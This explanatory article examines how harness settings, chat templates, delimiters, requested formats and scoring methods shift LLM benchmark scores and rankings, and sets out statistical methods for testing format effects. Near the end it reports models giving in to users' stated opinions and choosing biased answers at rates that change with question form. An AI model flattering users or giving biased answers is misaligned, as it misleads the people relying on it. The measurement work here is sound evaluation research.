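In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much like OpenAI's two settings.

The system prompt that ARC Prize published with the benchmark includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." Anything the model works out but leaves out of its reply is lost, so it has to choose on every turn which conclusions to write down.

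ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard, % | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, % | Provider Adapter, cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 | 39.1 |
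| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 | 59.8 |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. OpenAI's account of Sol suggests that the gap is wider at medium effort because a model that has to work out the game again on every turn depends heavily on how much it can reason within that turn.

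With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent even with effort set to "none". That setting should leave little or no private reasoning to preserve, so the score suggests that much of the adapter's benefit comes from keeping a fuller record of the game, although the model may also have done some reasoning in its visible replies.

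The Provider Adapter was cheaper at all four effort levels. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. In the Standard harness, more reasoning lowered the total cost because the model took fewer actions and so made fewer requests. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra averaged 51.7 percent fewer moves per game level than the human baseline.

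OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9 percent. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared this with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, 55 points more than Sol. Switching Astra to the adapter at the same effort level added another 36 points. Astra was a very large improvement over Sol, but the widely quoted comparison also included the effect of changing the harness.

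### The standings in late 2026

By late November 2026, the leading models had almost reached the maximum score, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That page gives one score per model and doesn't state the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard scores for three of the models, taken from results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

| Model | Score on ARC Prize's results page, % | Standard harness, % |
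|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46 | 49.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44 | not given |

The figures on the results page for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match the Provider Adapter scores that Faisal reports. Fable's figure is also far above its Standard score, so it probably comes from an adapter too.

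The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the results page, but Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of it with the Standard harness. Fable and Gemini 4 Argon differ by about a quarter of a point on the results page and by 31 points with the Standard harness.

These gaps may reflect how well each model writes notes for itself. They may also reflect training, since a model that has always had access to its past reasoning has had little need to learn to write them. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

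### Is a neutral harness fair?

ARC Prize chose a simple harness because it wants to measure how models handle problems they haven't been prepared for. A harness designed for the games could raise scores through its designers' ingenuity. The technical report compares the model to a person who walks into the testing centre with no briefing, practice or tools. Every model gets the same system prompt, which makes the scores easier to compare.

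ARC Prize also had evidence that scores from special harnesses can mislead, because a large gain on one game may not carry over to another. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent with and without the harness.

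OpenAI objects that the simple harness discards reasoning its models rely on. OpenAI trains them to reason before they act and to keep that reasoning as they work, and it deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The harness therefore tests the models in a condition that users of those products never encounter.

The comparison with a person in a testing centre supports OpenAI on this point. People playing the games remember what they were thinking one move earlier, and nobody would call that memory an external tool.

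The technical report had also concluded from the Duke result that the request format was not a limiting factor. But that result shows only that a model can succeed in that format with a suitable strategy. Three months later, Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed general settings without adding any strategy for the games.

The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the harness was simple but not neutral, because the same procedure put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

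In reply, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, which would exclude Schema. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, which would allow retained reasoning and compaction. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

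The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because a low Standard score can come from lost memory. It is less suitable for comparing models. The adapter keeps the reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and companies may differ in how well they summarise a long history, so the comparison is partly of their software. The Standard score is useful to a developer whose software keeps only the model's visible replies.

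### The same weights on different hosts

The companies behind commercial models control how their servers turn a conversation into tokens. Anyone can host an open-weight model, but each host has to handle that conversion itself. A faulty chat template can alter the history even when the developer sent the right messages and the weights are the same.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a message format called harmony, which puts reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the models do not work correctly in any other format. It tells hosts to drop old reasoning after the model has given a final answer, but to send it back while the model is still calling tools. A host that strips the reasoning after every tool call creates the same problem that OpenAI later found in the ARC-AGI-3 harness.

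Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, built the K2 Vendor Verifier test to compare other hosts with its own service. In the first results, from September 2025, the same 2,000 requests produced more than 500 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service and about 90 on the weakest host. Few of that host's calls were malformed. Far more often, the model finished its response without calling a tool, which an evaluator could easily mistake for an inability to use tools.

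A lower count doesn't by itself point to the chat template, because hosts may also store the weights at lower precision or choose tokens differently. Stronger evidence comes from vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, whose developers described three faults in its handling of Kimi K2 in October 2025:

1. The marker that opens the assistant's turn was missing, the same omission that Hugging Face warns about.
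2. An empty message reached the model as a piece of literal program notation instead of as nothing.
3. The software that reads tool calls rejected those whose identifiers did not follow an exact pattern. Older messages with a different style of identifier could lead the model to copy that style.

Fixing these faults more than quadrupled the number of valid tool calls, with no change to the model's weights. The first two faults changed what the model read. The third made the software discard calls the model had already written, so part of the improvement came from keeping those calls.

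## Benchmarks: one separator character that reorders the ranking

Benchmark prompts have no correct form, unlike chat templates, which a host can repair because each model has a correct one. Whoever builds the test has to choose many details unrelated to the questions, including which character separates the examples.

Many benchmarks put a few solved questions at the start of each prompt, before the question the model has to answer. Researchers call these in-context or few-shot examples. They show the model what form its answer should take, without any further training. This prompt contains two:

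```
2 + 2 = ? A: 3, B: 4. Answer: B
3 + 3 = ? A: 6, B: 7. Answer: A
4 + 4 = ? A: 7, B: 8. Answer:
```

A line break separates the examples here. If the test used `#` instead, it would come directly between "B" and the next question, on the same line.

### Thirty delimiters, the same questions

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Meta and New York University, measured how much the choice of separator matters. They tried the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols, such as the comma, `#` and `&`, and left the questions and examples unchanged. The main tests were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of the AI2-ARC science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The spread is the gap in points between the best and worst separator.

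| Model | Best on MMLU, % | Worst on MMLU, % | Spread, MMLU | Spread, CommonsenseQA | Spread, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0 (line break) | 33.7 (`&`) | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2 (`!`) | 64.2 (`)`) | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0 (`!`) | 40.1 (`$`) | 25.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2 (`!`) | 30.8 (`?`) | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 (`@`) | 33.0 (`?`) | 45.6 | not tested | not tested |

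The paper's headline figure for MMLU is 23 percent, close to Qwen's result. Its summary reports a spread of 23.5 points for Qwen, but the full results include a slightly lower score with `$` as the separator, which would make the spread slightly wider.

A spread depends only on the two most extreme delimiters, so it can exaggerate the usual effect. Gemma's 16-point spread on CommonsenseQA comes almost entirely from the question mark, which gave 65.0 percent. With the other 29 delimiters, Gemma scored between 79.0 and 81.4 percent. The effect on MMLU was more general, with a standard deviation across delimiters of about 4 to 6 points for the four open models.

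The question mark gave the lowest score in six of the 13 combinations of model and test. A question mark right after an answer may make the answer look doubtful, so it is probably a less neutral separator than a comma.

### Can the delimiter put any model first?

Su and colleagues report that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. These are the MMLU scores of the three smaller models with four of the delimiters:

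| Delimiter | Llama 3.1 8B, % | Qwen2.5 7B, % | Gemma 2 9B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| line break | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| `!` | 48.0 | 65.0 | 60.2 |
| `;` | 38.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 |
| `>` | 38.8 | 54.1 | 36.9 |

The three models score within about two points of each other when the delimiter is a line break, but Qwen leads Llama by 17 points when it is an exclamation mark. Llama never comes first when all three models use the same delimiter. Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma with the other five.

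Llama can rank first only if each model gets its own delimiter, for example a line break for Llama, `$` for Qwen and `?` for Gemma. Qwen's best score beats the worst score of Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times its size. A careful comparison would use the same delimiter for every model, but published scores often come from different test setups, as the ARC-AGI-3 results did.

### Model size, more examples and attention

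Increasing model size did not reliably reduce the spread. Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller spread than the 8B model on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but a larger one on CommonsenseQA.

Raising the number of examples from two to ten did not remove the problem either. On Banking77, which asks a model to sort bank customers' messages by topic, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy could range from 20 to 80 percent depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

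To investigate why the delimiter affects performance, Su and colleagues used a task in which the model finds a key in a list and returns the value beside it. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0 and 95 percent, depending on the delimiter. The researchers then measured each key's influence on the output by removing parts of the input and recording the change. The correct key's influence score was 25 percent higher with a line break than with a space, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that a good delimiter steers the model's attention to the relevant part of the examples.

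This is limited evidence about the cause. The measurement covers one model and two delimiters, and it captures influence on the output, not attention weights. A model must use the correct key to answer correctly, so greater influence may simply accompany better answers.

Familiarity from training explains only part of the pattern. Su and colleagues counted five delimiters in a public training set for another model family, and the line break was by far the most common. But the exclamation mark, which they did not count, gave the best MMLU score for three of the four open models.

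### Naming the delimiter in the prompt

A simple remedy is to add a line telling the model that the prompt contains multiple-choice questions with answers, separated by a given character. This raised the average score in all nine combinations of model and test but narrowed the spread in only five. The table shows the six combinations on CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

| Test | Model | Average, before and after, % | Spread, before and after |
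|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9, then 57.8 | 29.1, then 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 52.2, then 77.8 | 40.0, then 17.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7, then 83.1 | 5.1, then 2.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8, then 42.7 | 18.3, then 17.5 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7, then 76.5 | 16.1, then 16.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7, then 63.9 | 25.0, then 15.7 |

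Naming the delimiter may not account for all of the gain. The paper's instructions for repeating the tests suggest that the MMLU prompts already had an introductory line, while the CommonsenseQA prompts had none. The Llama models gained about 3 points on MMLU and more than 25 on CommonsenseQA, so they may have benefited mainly from being told that the questions were multiple-choice.

Su and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B on conversations with randomly varied delimiters, but this made it no more stable than ordinary training on the same data. After ordinary training, the model scored between 57.0 and 58.1 percent on MMLU with each of the 30 delimiters, so even a small model's scores can vary little between delimiters. Without the model's scores before training, it is unclear whether ordinary training made it stable.

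### Earlier studies of prompt format

Research like the delimiter study began with much older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that searches for a prompt's best and worst formats. It varies details such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options, without changing any words.

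With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest difference, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. When one model beat another by at least two points, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14 percent of the time. A format that suited one model was only slightly more likely than chance to suit another.

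*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts written entirely in plain text, Markdown, YAML or JSON on four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best in every case. On MMLU, a GPT-3.5 model scored 59.7 percent with JSON and 50.0 with Markdown, while a GPT-4 model scored 73.9 with JSON and 81.2 with Markdown.

In the same study, GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16 percent of the MMLU questions when the prompt changed from Markdown to JSON, while GPT-4 did so more than half the time. Two random guesses among four options would match 25 percent of the time, so the other 84 percent of GPT-3.5's responses probably include many that chose the same option but worded it differently.

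### Correct answers scored as wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from simple scoring programs, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

Some programs compare words. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words matches, so the answer gets half credit.

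In multiple-choice tests, the program often reads the probability that the model gives to each option letter as the next piece of text and records the most probable letter, without having the model write an answer. Suppose a model is about to write "The answer is B". It might give "The" a probability of 97 percent, "A" 1 percent and "B" half a percent, so the program would record A. One of Hua and colleagues' prompts asked for an answer beginning "I have chosen option", which makes a bare letter an unlikely first word.

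Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt that differed in wording and in how they labelled the options. They scored the answers with the usual scoring programs, where these existed, and with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the reference. With the usual scoring, Gemma 2 9B's results on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the prompt versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

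The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across prompts, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Automatic scoring can therefore work well if it accepts correct answers in different forms.

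In FormatSpread's results, which format did better could depend on how answers were scored. On a task about stereotypes, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3 percent under probability scoring when the words "passage" and "answer" had colons after them, and 82.6 percent without the colons. When the program checked the start of the written answer instead, the order reversed, and the model scored 61.2 percent with colons and 33.2 percent without. Sclar and colleagues also found that 24 percent of small format changes moved accuracy by at least five points when written answers were scored, compared with 11 percent when probabilities were used.

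### Which results survive

Some sensitivity to the prompt remains when people do the scoring. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Whether the answer was correct depended on the prompt for 27 percent of the questions overall and 48 percent of those from GPQA.

These changes mostly cancelled out in the averages, as in the code experiments. They also can't be attributed to format alone, since the prompts differed in wording and, for MATH, in their examples.

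The objection applies more strongly to the delimiter study, because it scored the open models by probability. Its scores are also suspiciously low. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44.2 percent across the delimiters but 82.6 percent in the judged test, and Gemma 2 9B averaged 60.9 percent across the delimiters but 90.3 percent in the judged test. The two studies used different prompts, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for a consistent setup rather than the best scores.

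GPT-4o had to write its answers because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. The standard program failed to read these answers, so the researchers wrote one that looks for a letter at the start of the response or after a word such as "answer" or "option". It would apparently miss a letter in bold type. Without a count of unreadable answers, we can't tell whether GPT-4o scored 33 percent with the question mark because it answered badly or because it answered in a style the program couldn't read.

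Changing the delimiter clearly changed what the models produced, and it would change the rankings on a benchmark scored the same way. But the results are much weaker evidence that the models knew less or reasoned worse. Hua and colleagues did not vary the delimiter between examples, so this experiment has yet to be run with a judge scoring the answers. In the code experiments, answers had to pass tests, so those flips are less likely to be the result of scoring that rejected an answer's wording.

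### Asking for JSON, XML or plain pairs

*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of format on models' writing by keeping the content fixed and changing only the requested output format. It tests 13 open-weight models on seven datasets. The models had to find names of people and places in a text, or details such as a city or a date in a spoken request. They returned their answers as JSON, as XML or as names and values within a line.

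The requested format changed results by 2 to 46 F1 points, depending on the model and dataset. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model returned. Because the source text stayed the same, a 46-point difference is poor evidence that the model misread it. The model may have made mistakes while writing the format, or the program may have failed to read the result.

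*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often unreadable answers were the problem. The study asked four models the same questions under five sets of instructions and collected 140,000 answers. One set required a JSON object and prohibited Markdown. Under those instructions, Phi-4 still began 85 percent of its answers with the Markdown marks that open a code block. The scoring program could read only 2.8 percent of its answers, and Phi-4 scored 0.7 percent.

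Phi-4's accuracy differed by an average of 76 points between its best and worst instructions, compared with 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Across all the tests, accuracy closely followed the share of readable answers, partly because every unreadable answer counts as wrong. Some instructions raised accuracy even when nearly all the answers were already readable, so Mehta suggests that format can influence reasoning too.

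Phi-4's error would matter in software that accepts only plain JSON, but the score of 0.7 percent is almost worthless as a measure of what the model knows.

### Tests on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models. Its closest equivalent to the delimiter test adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks to the beginning and end of the prompt. For each kind of change, the table shows the largest loss from any single change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

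| Model | Loss from added characters, points | Loss from typos and altered spacing, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

The two commercial models lost very little from added characters but still lost several points from typos and altered spacing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly less from those changes than any of the open models, and GPT-5 lost about as much as the most affected open model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use.

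A single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63 percent of cases, but a ranking can change when only two nearly tied models swap places.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt instead of the difficulty of the questions. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, and a is its average score, then on one benchmark

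brittleness = average of p(1 − p) / a(1 − a)

Suppose a model always gets 50 of 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. Its average score is 60 percent and its brittleness is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21 percent. Two versions chosen at random would give a flip rate of about 10 percent. Brittleness reached about 50 percent for some models. Each test ran only once, so these figures include any random variation between runs.

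Few-shot examples can distort the answers of later models too. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7 percent of a set of legal questions when the prompt included examples, although "yes" was correct for only about half. Without the examples, it answered "yes" to 45.5 percent and got 92.9 percent of the questions right. Removing examples changes the content of the prompt, so this is not purely a format effect. But anyone who saw only the result with examples would badly underestimate the model.

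Some recent models still lose points for misformatted answers. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on laboratory procedures, gives zero to any answer in the wrong format. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models made no formatting errors in 1,490 attempts each, while Kimi K3 made them in 4.2 percent of attempts and GLM 5.2 in 12.1 percent. If GLM 5.2's misformatted answers had been as good as its others, its average score would have been about 14 percent higher.

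## Designing tests that separate format effects from ability and intent

In many of the experiments so far, the answers changed along with the format, but chance, lost content or a scoring program that could not read the replies might explain part of the change. A tester can rule out most of these explanations by planning the comparison in advance.

### The procedure

1. Write the same data in two or more encodings.
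2. Have a program convert each version back and compare the result with the original data.
3. Run the same items in every encoding, and keep the instructions, model version, reasoning setting and answer format the same.
4. Run each encoding at least twice with nothing changed.
5. Score the answers by meaning, with the same scorer for every encoding.
6. Report the average score together with the spread between encodings, the flip rate and the number of flips between identical runs.

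The conversion check, which shows whether an encoding has lost information, should use the input the model receives after other software has shortened, resized or wrapped it. For a picture of a grid, the checking program can read the colour at the centre of each cell.

The answer format can also affect scores. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown substantially lowered the scores of open-weight models. Most of the loss came from the request itself rather than from software that forced the output to follow the format. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing. As in Fan's tests, having models reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy, so this order is safer for testing input encodings.

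### Flips between identical runs

Suppose a tester asks a model the same 200 questions in Markdown and in JSON, and 40 answers change between right and wrong, a flip rate of 20 percent. The tester then repeats each format unchanged, and an average of 24 answers, or 12 percent, flip between identical runs. The flip rate between formats is 8 percentage points higher than the rate between identical runs.

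Those 8 points are not a count of the questions that the format affects. Let p be the chance that the model answers a question correctly in Markdown and q the chance in JSON. If the runs are independent, the chance of a flip between formats is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Between two Markdown runs it is 2p(1 − p), and between two JSON runs 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates from the rate between formats leaves

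excess = (p − q)²

averaged over the questions. An excess of 8 points could mean that 16 of the 200 questions went from always right to always wrong, or the reverse. It could also mean that the chance of a correct answer shifted by 50 points on 64 questions. More repeats of each question would help to tell these cases apart. The excess is also uncertain with only 200 questions. Treating the two flip counts as independent gives a rough 95 percent interval from 1 to 15 points.

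A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, is set to zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at this setting produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces such differences to small variations in token probabilities, which matter most when a probability is between 0.2 and 0.8.

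Different wording doesn't always mean a different result, so the baseline has to come from the scored answers. The baseline can also vary widely within one test. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave models flawed problems to see whether they would reject them. In one group of 18 problems, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11, even though its total rejections barely changed, from 9 to 8. In another group, it gave the same verdict on 19 of 20.

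### A paired test for gains and losses

The flip rate shows how many answers changed. Whether one format is better than the other depends on the direction of the changes, and McNemar's test measures this. It drops every question with the same result in both formats, since, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes in its account of the method, those questions are uninformative. If neither format is better, each remaining flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. With g gains and l losses,

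p-value = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of g and l)

where X is the number of heads in g + l fair tosses, and the result is capped at 1. The 40 flips in the example could fall out in several ways:

| Losses | Gains | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 14 | −6 points | 0.08 |
| 30 | 10 | −10 points | 0.002 |

The tester doesn't need to subtract the 24 chance flips first, because the test already assumes that chance flips are equally likely in either direction. But the test can't replace the flip rate, because a format that helps 20 questions and harms 20 others, as in the first row, has a large effect and a p-value of 1.

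Counting repeated runs as new questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every repeat produces the same gains and losses. Three identical copies of the 26 losses and 14 gains would lower the p-value from 0.08 to about 0.001 without adding any information. Averaging each question's repeats before comparing the formats avoids this.

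A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two formats are equivalent. To show equivalence, a tester has to choose in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the plausible range for the difference lies inside that margin. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, set a margin of 2 points when comparing a model asked directly with the same model run in an agent loop called ReAct. The loop lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with a 90 percent interval from 0.3 to 1.2, so the difference was statistically significant but too small to matter by that standard. With a flip rate of 20 percent, a test needs about 1,400 questions to establish equivalence within 2 points, even if the two formats score exactly the same.

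### Comparing many formats

Comparing every pair of ten formats takes 45 tests. If all ten were equally good, a tester who accepted every p-value below 0.05 would expect about two false discoveries. Comparing one baseline with each of the other nine formats reduces the number of tests to nine.

The tester applies Holm's correction to the remaining tests. She sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The split of 30 losses and 10 gains, with a p-value of 0.002, would be significant as the smallest of nine p-values, where the threshold is 0.0056, but not as the smallest of 45, where it is 0.0011.

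Published rankings often skip this step. Chandrahas (*evalci*, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairs. Mandujano Reyes (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026) analyses all the language models and questions in one statistical model, which would also suit a comparison of several formats of one test.

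Testers should treat the spread between the best and worst format with similar caution, because it tends to grow with the number of formats tested. In the 200-question example, the chance flips alone give each score a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If all the formats were equally good, two would typically differ by about 2 points, the best and worst of ten by about 5, and the best and worst of 30 by about 7. The 30 separators that Su and colleagues tested produced much larger spreads, but chance alone may explain a 5-point spread across ten formats. Testers should report how many formats they tried and how large a spread chance would produce.

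### Estimating scores without running every format

A few independent choices can produce too many formats to test easily. Four notations, two orders, three ways to mark a missing value and two ways to place column names make 48 formats. Drawing combinations at random from a full list of the choices gives a fairer picture than picking a few by hand, because the results then apply to a defined set of formats. Some current tests already vary the wording of each question. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which covers literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten wordings for each of 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model.

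Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost by running each format on only some of the questions and estimating the rest. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a model from educational testing. Each format i has an ease θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where Yᵢⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program finds the values of θ and β that best fit the answers it has. Then, for a test of J questions, it estimates the score of format i as

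Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × (sum of Yᵢⱼ over the questions run + sum of the predicted chances over the others)

Sorting the estimated scores gives the whole distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled user might get.

For each run, PromptEval picks a format with the fewest runs so far, then, from the questions not yet run in that format, one with the fewest runs overall. This avoids leaving some formats with very few answers, as a purely random choice would. With 20 formats and 200 questions, 1,000 runs instead of the full 4,000 would give each format 50 questions and each question five formats.

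On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates, using only as many questions as two full runs of the test. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so two runs allow roughly 280 per template. On a 200-question test, two runs would allow four per template, which is too few to say much about any one format.

The model also assumes that a format makes every question easier or harder to the same degree. That assumption did not hold in the table experiments, where writing a table by column helped on wide tables and hurt on tall ones. PromptEval can still estimate average scores, but its predictions for single questions could be badly wrong, so measuring flips requires real answers to the same questions in both formats.

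### Checking what the model read

A lower score in one format doesn't show whether the model misread the data or reasoned badly about it. A perception check tests the reading separately by asking the model to restate something the task depends on, such as the stock figure for part 0071, the number of rows, or the position of the red cell in a grid. A program can mark these answers exactly.

If the model fails both the check and the task, it probably misread the input. If it restates every value the task needs and still gets the task wrong, it probably reasoned incorrectly. Restating one cell correctly is weak evidence that the model read the input correctly, because a task may depend on dozens of cells. The tester should also run the check on tasks the model solved. If the model fails the check nearly as often on those, the check is testing something the task doesn't require.

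Asking for the restatement before the task can itself help the model, partly because it puts the relevant values next to the question. The descriptions in Wang and colleagues' two-stage puzzle experiment have the same problem. The check can also hurt performance, as when GPT-5.2 did much worse on mathematics problems after transcribing them from images.

The check therefore belongs in a separate conversation when its purpose is diagnosis. Running the task with and without the check shows how much the check changes the results. A third version, in which the model first restates an irrelevant cell, helps separate the benefit of reading the right value from the benefit of writing more text. If restating the right value clearly helps, a developer may want to keep that step in the finished product.

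### Safety scores that move with the format

Safety tests are harder to interpret than ability tests. Many have no single correct answer, and people are more likely to read a bad score as a sign of what the model is disposed to do.

Gringras gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Some questions tested for sycophancy, meaning whether a model gives in to a user's stated opinion. Others came from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. MMLU questions, which have no safety content, served as a comparison.

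| Test | Multiple choice, % safe or correct | Open-ended, % safe or correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4 | 76.2 |

The form of the question also changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57.1 percent to Opus 4.6's 42.1 percent, but Opus 4.6 led in open-ended form, with 75.0 percent to GPT-5.2's 60.0 percent.

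This comparison would fail the conversion check, because the open-ended question leaves out the answer options, including the sycophantic one, and nobody can rebuild them from it. The scoring also differed, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole measurement method rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety.

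The judge's own prompt can change a safety score just as much. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the models' responses fixed and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them with 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of responses it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from rewording rather than from the differences in method that Zhang built into the prompts. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt was most accurate.

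Scoring by meaning addresses the objection from Hua and colleagues about answers the scorer fails to read, but the judge can introduce errors of its own. The tester should use the same judge prompt throughout, hide the format from the judge where possible, and have people label a sample of answers from every format.

### Formatting faults that look like bad intent

Gringras also tested software that splits a question into parts, has a model answer each part in a separate request, and combines the results. The average safety score fell from 75.9 to 68.6 percent. On ambiguous BBQ questions, where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a biased answer 28.9 percent of the time, up from 2.7 percent. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the model's safety training fails when the model is part of a larger system.

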